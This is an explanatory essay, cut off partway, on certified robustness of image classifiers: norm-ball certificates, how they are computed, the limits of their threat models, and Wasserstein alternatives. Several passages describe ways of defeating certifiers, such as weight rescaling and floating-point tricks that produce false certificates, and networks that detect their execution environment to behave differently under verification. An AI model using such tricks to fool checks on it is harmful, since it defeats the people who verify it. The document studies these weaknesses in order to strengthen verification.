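# Does certified norm-ball robustness matter for the safety of advanced AI?

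## What a norm-ball certificate is and how it is computed

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that tries to prove mathematically that small changes to an input cannot change a model's answer. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. It usually covers a norm ball, which is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. Most results concern image classifiers, which are neural networks that take an image as a list of pixel values, compute a score for each of a fixed set of classes, and answer with the class that scores highest.

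The work began with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change in pixel values that would make the network choose a particular wrong class. The search succeeded for every image and network they tested. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", though a person could hardly tell them from the originals. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples. Random changes seldom produce them. When random noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable to people, the network still classified about half of them correctly, but optimised changes about sixteen times smaller reduced accuracy to zero.

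Testing alone cannot show that a network is free of such inputs, because a failed attack may have been too weak to find one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a handwritten "eight" for which a standard attack failed to change the network's answer, despite running for 200 steps from each of ten random starting points. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network answer "two". A certificate rules out every such change within the limit, including any that attacks would miss.

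### Norm balls and local robustness

A proof about small changes needs a definition of small. For a change δ with components δ₁, …, δ_d (one per pixel value), the ℓp norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With p = 2, the ℓp norm is ordinary straight-line distance. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest single component, so an ℓ∞ limit caps how much each pixel value can change but not how many can change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives examples of scale for ℓ2. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 1 is enough to turn one pixel value from black to white, or to shift 1,000 of them by 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows that same 8-level shift in every value of the image at once. For a 224 by 224 colour image, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 12, so a radius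 means little unless the norm is stated.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define the property to be proved. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at an input x if

$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every input } x'$$

The ball is the threat model, the set of changes that an attacker or the world is assumed to be able to make. The statement is "local" because it concerns one input x, and each new input needs its own proof.

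The definition of a certificate does not require the model's answer to be correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a model that is confidently wrong at x can have a valid certificate there, in which case it gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at radius ε. One ImageNet classifier built by Cohen and colleagues classified 67% of photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

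A certifier is the program that attempts the proof. It is sound if it never certifies an input when some change within the ball could alter the model's answer. A complete certifier settles every case with either a proof or an adversarial example, while an incomplete one may return "unknown" on an input that is in fact robust. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under the best available attack is an upper bound. The gap between the two reflects both real fragility and the weakness of the certifier and the attack.

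### Why complete verification is hard

Most networks in this literature use ReLU units, which pass positive values through unchanged (on) and replace negative ones with zero (off). If each unit's state were fixed in advance, the network would be a linear function, and linear programming would settle the question quickly. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that no general shortcut is likely to exist. Verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Their proof turns a classic member of that family, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses at once, each clause being an "or" of three terms. With true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU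 computes a clause:

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3))$$

The output for each clause is 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 otherwise. The network's output is the sum over all n clauses, so determining whether it can equal n is equivalent to solving the original puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle.

This is a worst-case result, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. Several of those specifications (formal statements of the property to prove) did not involve norm balls. One was that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They could write this down formally because the inputs were a few physical quantities such as distance,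 angle and speed. For larger networks, certifiers mostly gain speed by giving up completeness, in three main ways.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation pushes the whole ball through the network and computes, layer by layer, limits on every value the network can take. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each unit, so that the set of possible values is always a box. Gowal and colleagues describe the box by its centre c and its half-widths r. A linear layer with weights W and offsets b maps them to

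$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. A ReLU is easier still: apply it to both ends of each interval. If at the last layer the lowest possible score of the winning class lies above the highest possible score of every other class, the input is certified. All this costs about as much as running the network twice.

A box gives the range of each value but not which values can occur together, so the bounds computed from it can be loose. For example, if an input x lies between −1 and 1, the units max(0, x) and max(0, −x) each range from 0 to 1, and interval arithmetic bounds their sum by 2. But the two are never positive together, so their sum never exceeds 1. These overestimates compound over many layers, and on ordinary networks the final intervals are often too wide to prove anything.

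CROWN, the method of *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), narrows these bounds by bounding each unit between straight lines instead of constants. In the small example, the line (x + 1)/2 lies above the first unit and (1 − x)/2 above the second. The x terms cancel, so the two lines sum to exactly 1. Where lines are still too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, for instance x ≥ 0 and x < 0, and bounds each one separately. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that the bounding methods alone are sound but incomplete, while repeated splitting gives a definite answer unless time runs out first. The verifier α,β-CROWN, an entrant in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026),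 combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It tunes the slopes of its lines by gradient ascent and builds the splits into the bound computation, so that graphics processors can handle thousands of cases in parallel.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing leaves the network's internals alone and certifies a different classifier built on top of it. Given any base classifier f, the smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f returns most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. Suppose f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's answer is then constant within the ℓ2 radius

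$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 1.16.

Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, which limits how many votes the majority class can lose. Among all classifiers consistent with the observed votes, the one that loses the most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its loss has an exact formula. The certified radius is the distance at which this worst-case classifier would lose its majority. The result is therefore tight, meaning that no method can certify a larger ball from the vote shares alone.

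Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, it applies to networks of any size, and in 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-resolution ImageNet photographs. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from many noisy copies of the input, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. The number of copies also caps the radius. If 100,000 copies all agree and we accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, we can conclude only that p_A exceeds about 0.99993, which limits R to roughly 3.8σ however robust g is. Mangal and colleagues remark that sampling takes so much computation that papers typically evaluate on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images.

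### Lipschitz bounds and the margin certificate

The last route asks how sensitive the network is overall. A function's Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If an input moves by an ℓ2 distance of ε, the list of class scores moves by at most Lε. The most efficient way to spend that movement on changing the answer is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up equally, by Lε/√2 each, which closes the gap between them by √2·Lε. No change of answer is possible until the gap is gone. So the certified radius is

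$$\text{radius} = \frac{\text{top score} - \text{runner-up score}}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* and used it to certify networks. Brau and colleagues state it for the other norms, where a different constant replaces √2 (for ℓ∞ it is 2, with L measured in that norm). Once L is known, a certificate requires only the scores from one ordinary run of the network.

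Suppose the top two scores are 3.1 and 2.4, and L = 1. The gap is 0.7, so the radius is 0.7/1.414, or 0.495. On the pixel scale above, that covers a change of about half the full range in one value, or about 4 brightness levels in each of a thousand values.

The certificate depends on the Lipschitz constant L, but Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a two-layer network. An upper bound is easier to compute. When one function feeds another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. A linear layer's constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix (the most it can lengthen any vector), and a ReLU's is 1, so multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a bound for the network.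 In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues calculated layer-by-layer values for AlexNet and found that they ranged from 2.75 to 11 across its eight main layers. The product of these values is about 790,000.

Suppose the network with scores 3.1 and 2.4 still has a true constant of 1, but we can prove only that each of its 20 layers has a constant of at most 1.5. The product of these bounds is 1.5²⁰, about 3,325. The certified radius then drops from 0.495 to about 0.00015, even though the network is exactly as robust as before. The smallest possible change to an ordinary digital image, one brightness level in one value, has size 1/255, or about 0.004, so the certified ball contains no other such image.

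The product bound is this loose for real networks too. Scaman and Virmaux trained small networks with only two inputs, so that a grid search could closely approximate the true constant. For a network of 4 layers, the product was 33 and the true value about 6.6. At 10 layers, the product was 19,248 and the true value about 17. Their refined method lowered the 10-layer bound to 2,463, which is still more than a hundred times too high. The product overestimates the constant because each layer stretches some directions much more than others. It is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most comes out aligned with the direction the next layer stretches most. In trained networks these directions tend not to line up, and each further layer adds another mismatch.

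Tsuzuku and colleagues broke down the gap between a conventionally trained image classifier's certified radius and the distance to the nearest adversarial example they could find. The computed bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true Lipschitz constant, while the remaining steps accounted for factors of only 1.13 and 1.82. (The 40 is probably somewhat too high, since they estimated the true constant from the steepest gradient they found, and a steeper one may exist.) Nearly all of the gap came from how the bound was computed rather than from the network.

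A small certified radius, or none, is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile. Szegedy and colleagues noted early on that a small bound on the Lipschitz constant guarantees that adversarial examples cannot appear, but a large bound does not show that they exist. Researchers have responded by building networks whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. This does not work for self-attention, the central component of today's language models, in its standard form, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

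### From classifiers to frontier models

However it is computed, a norm-ball certificate guarantees that a particular classifier's answer on a particular input does not change anywhere in a given ball around that input. This guarantee is hard to apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because they write text and code, use tools and act over many steps, so there is often no single label to hold fixed. They can also fail, sometimes seriously, on an ordinary request that nobody has perturbed. The question is whether proofs about small changes to a classifier's input bear on failures of that kind and, if not, whether the methods behind the proofs do.

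## What a certificate guarantees and whether norm balls describe real threats

A certificate covers one input. People who deploy a classifier want to know how it will behave on inputs they have not seen, some of which an attacker may have altered. Mangal and colleagues proved two theorems that relate certificates to that behavior. One concerns certified accuracy on test data, which developers measure before deployment, and the other concerns certificates that a deployed system computes for each input as it arrives.

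### Certified accuracy as a floor under attack

Suppose that inputs come from some distribution D, and that an attacker may add to each one any change of size at most ε. The attacker can know everything about the model and use any method, including random choice. The attacks turn D into a new distribution D′, and the post-training theorem states that for every D′ the attacker can produce,

$$\text{certified accuracy on } D \;\le\; \text{accuracy on } D'$$

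The proof starts with an input x that the model classifies correctly and that has a certificate. For any change δ the attacker can make, x + δ lies inside the ball, so the model's answer stays the same. If the correct answer also stays the same, the model is still right. Every such input therefore counts as correct after the attack, and any other input the model gets right adds to the total.

To ensure that the correct answer stays the same, the theorem assumes that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart and that the true label is constant throughout the ball around each input. Mangal and colleagues call these assumptions mild and cite measurements showing that standard datasets satisfy the first. Those measurements cover only the images in a dataset, so they don't test the second assumption, which also concerns altered images that no dataset contains. The second assumption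 can fail even when the first holds, as experiments on handwritten digits show later in this section.

A test set gives only an estimate of certified accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. At 95% confidence, the true figure could be up to 5.5 percentage points below one measured on 500 images, or 1.2 points below one measured on 10,000. These limits apply to future inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the test set. If a hospital buys a new scanner that produces different-looking images, the old figure no longer bounds certified accuracy on them, although a certifier can still check each new image separately.

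### Certifying an input that may already have been altered

A deployed system has access only to the input it receives, which may have been altered. Mangal and colleagues consider a model that answers when the certifier succeeds and abstains when it fails. If the model answers on an input x, the certificate guarantees the same answer everywhere within ε of x. If an attacker made x by moving an original input x₀ by at most ε, then x₀ also lies within ε of x, so the attack did not change the model's answer. This holds even if the operator does not have x₀ or know whether an attack took place.

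When the model abstains, there is no guarantee in either direction. Mangal and colleagues add that an attacker can alter inputs so that the check fails and the model abstains, which makes the system less useful without causing a wrong prediction.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that all this falls well short of security. They point out that a certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently, though papers often describe it as a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the model's answer is already wrong, the nearest change of class may be a change to the right answer. Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and always returns the same class with probability 0.75. Under randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5, the formula for the certified radius gives 0.34 for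 every image. With ten equally common classes, this classifier's certified accuracy is 10%, which a labelled test set would reveal but the certificates alone would not.

Ordinary models also give wrong answers that have valid certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports results for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, 46.12% of the test images were certified, but only 35.95% were both certified and classified correctly, so about 22% of the certified answers were wrong. Certified answers were still more reliable than answers overall, since the model was right on 78% of certified images and 57.7% of all images. On handwritten digits, where their model was far more accurate, fewer than one in 200 certified answers was wrong.

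Attackers can produce such cases deliberately. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed an attack that does not cap the size of the change but penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, shifts in average colour and differences between the colour channels. The resulting changes are smooth variations in light and shade that look natural but are large in every ℓp norm. To fool randomized smoothing, the attack optimises over hundreds of noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier assigns most of them to the same wrong class. In one ImageNet example, the smoothed classifier mislabelled the altered photograph and certified it at a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

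Attacked inputs do not always have smaller radii than untouched ones, even though they should lie near a class boundary. Cullen and colleagues warn that expecting smaller radii is only a rule of thumb, and measurements by Ghiasi and colleagues support this. On CIFAR-10, attacked images had larger average radii than untouched ones at all four noise levels (0.65 against 0.47 at σ = 0.5, for instance). On ImageNet, they had smaller average radii at two of the three noise levels.

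None of this contradicts the inference-time theorem, which assumes an attacker who stays within ε. The attack by Ghiasi and colleagues works by exceeding ε, and they note that the certificates it obtains are technically correct. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certified prediction stays constant against an attacker known to stay within the certified radius. Mangal and colleagues prove only that the answer matches the one the model would have given without the attack. Neither side has proved that the original answer was right. Brau and colleagues explain that proving this would require access to the ground truth while the model is running, which no current method comes close to providing.

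How people will use certificates remains in dispute. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead buyers to drop other safeguards, and they call the likely outcome security theatre. They support this prediction with argument, not with studies of users. They go too far when they argue that the only actionable information a certificate currently offers is its absence, because a valid certificate rules out one kind of successful tampering, and a certificate may be missing only because the certifier is weak. Their warning about disclosure is more practical. An attacker can learn from a published radius where not to search, so they argue that operators should show certificates only to people they trust.

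### Whether the certifier itself is right

Both theorems assume a sound certifier, but a certifier is a program and can have bugs. Tobler and colleagues examined the published code of a Lipschitz certifier that several of Mangal's co-authors had built. They trained a digit classifier with no special robustness to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The two changes cancel, so the network was as sensitive to changes in its input as before. The certifier nevertheless reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Within that radius, Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

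The cause was a precaution against dividing by zero. To estimate how much a layer can stretch its input, the code repeatedly applies the layer's weights to a vector and divides the result by its length to rescale it to length one. Before dividing, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. When the weights are very small, the vector's true length is far below 10⁻⁹, so the rescaled vector comes out too short. The error builds up with each repetition and makes the estimated Lipschitz constant much too small, so every certified radius is too large.

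The same code also certified any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius, even though such an input is on the boundary between classes. The estimation method approaches the true constant from below, so even a correct implementation can stop at a value that is too small.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks mathematical proofs about the code. Their certifier approaches the constant from above and calculates with exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. It certified 95.74% of the digit images at radius 0.3, almost as many as the 95.76% that the older code certified on the same model. But the computation took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, and both networks are tiny by current standards.

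A certifier that computes with exact fractions can still issue false certificates, because the network itself runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every intermediate result. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for and found false certificates from the formally verified certifier. For normally trained networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, they appeared only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii reached 9 × 10⁻³. A search of the certified test images found none at the radii researchers normally use.

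Murray then deliberately altered the digit classifier by adding one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. Mathematically, the two steps almost cancel. In floating point, the rounding errors on the huge intermediate values remain after the subtraction and can outweigh the real signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another ordinary digital image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same change produced 204 false certificates on a dataset of clothing images and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of all certificates there). These are minimum counts because the search can miss cases.

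Murray also built a certifier that closes this gap for small networks. It calculates how much rounding could change the scores anywhere in the ball and requires the winning margin to exceed that amount as well. It rejects every certificate that the search refuted and still takes only milliseconds per image.

Rounding also depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in standard 64-bit arithmetic that rounds downwards, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and switch to different behaviour in a chosen environment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this.

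These failures matter little to developers who certify their own honestly trained models, but they matter much more when the person relying on the certificate does not trust the person who supplied the weights, as when a company downloads a model or a regulator inspects one. Today's large language models also commonly run in 16-bit or coarser formats, which have larger rounding errors. A proof about such a model would have to cover the arithmetic and the hardware as well as the weights.

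### Attackers who do not stay inside the ball

Even with flawless software, a certificate is only as useful as its threat model. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real products and services whose attackers face the restriction that norm balls represent. They sorted attackers by what each is free to submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
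|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that a person cannot detect | They found no compelling case |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | Cropping a pay-per-view boxing match so that an illegal stream gets past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and security guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
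| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Norm balls fit the first row best, but still poorly. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change in every ℓp norm. In the other rows, the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. For example, viewers of a pirated boxing match will put up with a cropped picture. A common motivating example in papers on adversarial examples is a stop sign that someone has subtly altered to make a self-driving car crash, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that the attacker could simply knock the sign over.

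Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) make the same criticism in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Malware does not have to resemble any particular harmless program, and someone trying to evade a copyright filter can rotate the image or distort it in some new way. They advise against focusing too heavily on any one simplified problem, but they list better certificates among the directions they want researchers to pursue.

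Gilmer and colleagues tested how well robustness inside a norm ball carries over to changes outside it. They used the leading digit classifier of the time, which had withstood every known attack within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3. They could fool it on every image by altering only the background pixels, which left the digit plainly legible. Drawing a single straight line at random across the image also fooled it, typically within six attempts and without any knowledge of the model. The classifier was not certified, but a certificate at radius 0.3 would not have covered these changes.

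An attacker can escape a certificate by switching to a different norm. Cullen and colleagues show that an ℓ2 certificate of radius r, on inputs with d values, guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level. Brightening the whole photograph by a single level, which nobody would notice, takes it outside the certified ball.

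Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers are not confined to norm balls, but argue mainly that norm-ball robustness is a minimal requirement. If a meaningless change to the pixels flips a classifier's answer, the classifier must be relying on something unrelated to the object in the picture, and people should hesitate to trust it in a security-critical role.

For small radii this is a reasonable standard for a classifier, but it is weaker than it sounds. It requires robustness, which a network can have without a certificate. A safe system does not strictly need to meet it, either. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a self-driving car must cope with stop signs that have blown over or were never put up, so its designers have to plan for a missed sign however robust the detector is. The standard is also only a minimum, so a system that meets it may still fail on other inputs. Someone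 who wants dangerous instructions from a chatbot can type any text at all, which is the case in the last row of the table.

Mangal and colleagues also argue that work on norm balls helps with other kinds of change. The rotations of an image do not form a norm ball in pixel space, but a range of rotation angles forms one in a single dimension, and researchers have adapted certification methods to it. This argument applies wherever a few numbers can describe the change. Mangal and colleagues add that training for norm-ball robustness sometimes makes models more robust to other changes, but the background experiment shows that this effect is not reliable.

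Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both the 2015 paper that established the norm-ball metric and the Gilmer paper. According to the Gilmer paper, he and his 2015 co-authors meant the metric as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solutions would generalise. Three years later, the best solutions mostly optimised the metric directly and did not seem to carry over to other threat models. In a note to the Gilmer paper, Goodfellow nonetheless defends research on small perturbations as basic science that may help security later.

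### Attackers with less control than the ball allows

Norm balls can also overstate what an attacker can do. Mangal and colleagues report that critics consider the threat model both too weak and too strong. It is too strong because it lets the attacker set every pixel independently, which requires complete control of the model's input. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign does not have that control over what a passing car's camera records. Hendrycks and colleagues add that many attackers cannot see inside the model and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. The operator may be able to limit how many inputs they submit.

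A certificate is safer when its threat model is too strong than when it is too weak, because a proof that covers every change in the ball also covers the few that a weaker attacker could make. But a certifier that guards against changes no real attacker could make will reject inputs that are safe in practice, and training against those changes can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Lower accuracy is itself a security problem. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Any defence that increases errors on ordinary inputs makes this easier. They reproduce a comparison in which one defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how to count errors. He argues that a rare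 error can matter more than its frequency suggests, because an attacker can exploit a predictable error repeatedly. On either view, a certificate can't show whether the defence is worth the lost accuracy, because that depends on who will use the system.

Mangal and colleagues reply that this tradeoff is not inevitable. If the classes are separated, there is a function that is accurate, robust and easy to certify, although they concede that it may be difficult to train a network to learn it.

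### Small changes that alter the right answer

The objections so far concern changes that a norm ball leaves out, but a ball can also include changes that it shouldn't, because some small changes give the input a different meaning. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5. A model that still answers "3" is wrong because it is too insensitive to the change. They call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples.

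To alter a test digit automatically, the researchers searched the dataset for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the norm limit permitted. They also edited 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of images and hand editing on 88%.

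These rates are less surprising given what the limit allows. Pixel values run from 0 for the black background to 1 for white ink. A limit of 0.4 lets an editor raise any part of the background to 0.4 and lower any part of the digit to 0.6. A limit of 0.5 would let an editor turn every image into the same uniform grey.

The researchers then tested their images on a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at the same limit. On the automatically generated images, it gave the original label 96% of the time, roughly in line with its certificates, but its label matched what people now saw 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, agreement with people fell to 12%, about the rate expected from guessing, even though the certificates were mathematically valid throughout.

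The post-training theorem assumes that the correct label is constant across the ball. That assumption fails here, so certified accuracy is not a lower bound on accuracy under attack. The assumption can fail even when the classes are well separated in the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues note that the dataset's digits are all centred and straightened, so even an infinitely large version of it might not contain their altered images. A model can therefore be certifiably stable around every image in the dataset and wrong about many images between them.

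Robust training made the problem worse. When people read a digit altered within a limit of 0.3 as a new digit, an undefended network agreed with them 33% of the time, while a network trained to resist changes of that size never did. Networks trained against changes below 0.1 also did worse than undefended ones. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but the models trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

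Whether the true label stays constant within a norm ball depends on the radius. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, at an ℓ2 distance of 19. Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, which is about 40 times smaller, so the true label is probably constant within that radius for most photographs. Photographs in which the labelled object is tiny are an exception, because a small change can erase it. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, some researchers have aimed for robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 32/255, where a well-chosen change can turn one class into another. Requiring a constant prediction within a small ball is therefore usually correct, but it covers very few changes. As the ball grows, the same requirement eventually forces the model to give wrong answers.

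A better measure of distance would relieve this tension, but Mangal and colleagues reply that nobody can write down a perfect one, because semantic similarity (whether two inputs mean the same thing to a person) has no general formal definition. A second neural network could measure similarity, but an attacker could then fool it and the classifier together, and the proof would be worthless.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A distance is aligned if, for every input, all inputs with the same true label are closer than any input with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new input perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example and copying its label.

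The reply is correct, but it isn't a sufficient defense for Mangal and colleagues. It explains why researchers settle for norm balls without showing that norm balls describe what attackers do. It also rules out only a perfect measure of semantic similarity. People can exactly define many sets that fall between pixel distance and perfect semantic similarity, such as ranges of rotation angles or the aircraft positions that Katz and colleagues used, and researchers have built certificates on several alternative distances.

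### Whether certificates end the cycle of attack and repair

In the third reply, Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is the way out of a cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others break it with a stronger attack. A proof, they argue, covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. By 2018, according to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown that a combined 18 published defences were less robust than originally reported.

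This is the strongest of the three replies. If the certifier is sound and accounts for rounding, an attacker who has to stay within ε cannot change the answer, however much computing power or ingenuity they have.

Other attackers can get around the certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues used changes larger than ε, Tramèr and colleagues altered inputs so that the correct answer changed but the model's did not, and Tobler and colleagues attacked the certifier's code. Flaws in the code are an engineering problem, and verified certifiers show that it is solvable, at least for small networks. The other two problems come from the choice of the ball, which better proof techniques cannot correct. Someone has to examine the particular system and decide which changes its attackers can make and which of those should not change the answer. For most of the attackers that Gilmer and colleagues describe, a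 ball around a given input is the wrong set of inputs to consider.

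## Threat models closer to meaning: perceptual, Wasserstein and generative

A certificate needs an exactly defined set of inputs, but that set does not have to be an ℓp ball. For images, researchers have tried three main replacements. Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness must move between pixels and how far. Perceptual distance compares images using a neural network trained on images. Generative threat models use every version of the original that a generative model can produce, instead of a distance between images. All three aim to capture changes that people ignore but that produce a large pixel distance, such as a small shift or a change of lighting.

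### Moving brightness instead of changing it

Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, treats an image as a quantity of brightness spread over a grid, rescaled so that the total is 1. A transport plan Π lists how much brightness to carry from each pixel i to each pixel j, and C_ij is the cost per unit, usually the number of pixels between them. The distance from image x to image y is the cost of the cheapest plan that turns one into the other:

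$$W(x, y) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \;\; \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = y_j$$

If the only white pixel in a black image moves one place to the right, one value falls from 1 to 0 and its neighbour rises from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ distance is therefore 1 (the largest possible), the ℓ2 distance is √2, and the 1-Wasserstein distance is one pixel. If the pixel moves ten places instead, both norm distances stay the same but the Wasserstein distance rises to ten pixels. In an image with 100 white pixels, moving one of them by one place gives a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01 pixels, because that pixel holds a hundredth of the brightness.

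A change can also be small in ℓ∞ and large in transport cost. Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide, white on the left half and black on the right. Darken every white pixel by 8/255 and brighten every black one by the same amount. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.03, but 3% of the brightness moves 16 columns, so the transport cost is about 0.5. A Wasserstein ball therefore differs from a norm ball in shape, not just in size.

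In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) adapted a standard attack to the Wasserstein distance. At each step, the attack changes the image to increase the classifier's error, then moves the result to the nearest point inside the ball. A simple formula gives that point for a norm ball, but finding it for a Wasserstein ball is an optimisation problem with a variable for every pair of pixels. They therefore solved an approximate version and let brightness move only within a 5 by 5 patch.

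At a radius of 0.1, which allows a tenth of an image's brightness to move by one pixel, the Wasserstein attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Training on attacked images raised accuracy under attack to 76%. A smaller network had certified training against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255, and its accuracy fell only from 66% to 61%, although its training did not include Wasserstein attacks.

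Later attacks showed that these robustness figures were too high. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) found that the approximate method stopped well inside the ball. In a test where the correct answer lay at distance 0.5, it returned points at distances between 0.27 and 0.44. The paper's exact method reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of 0.005, compared with 65.6% under the earlier attack.

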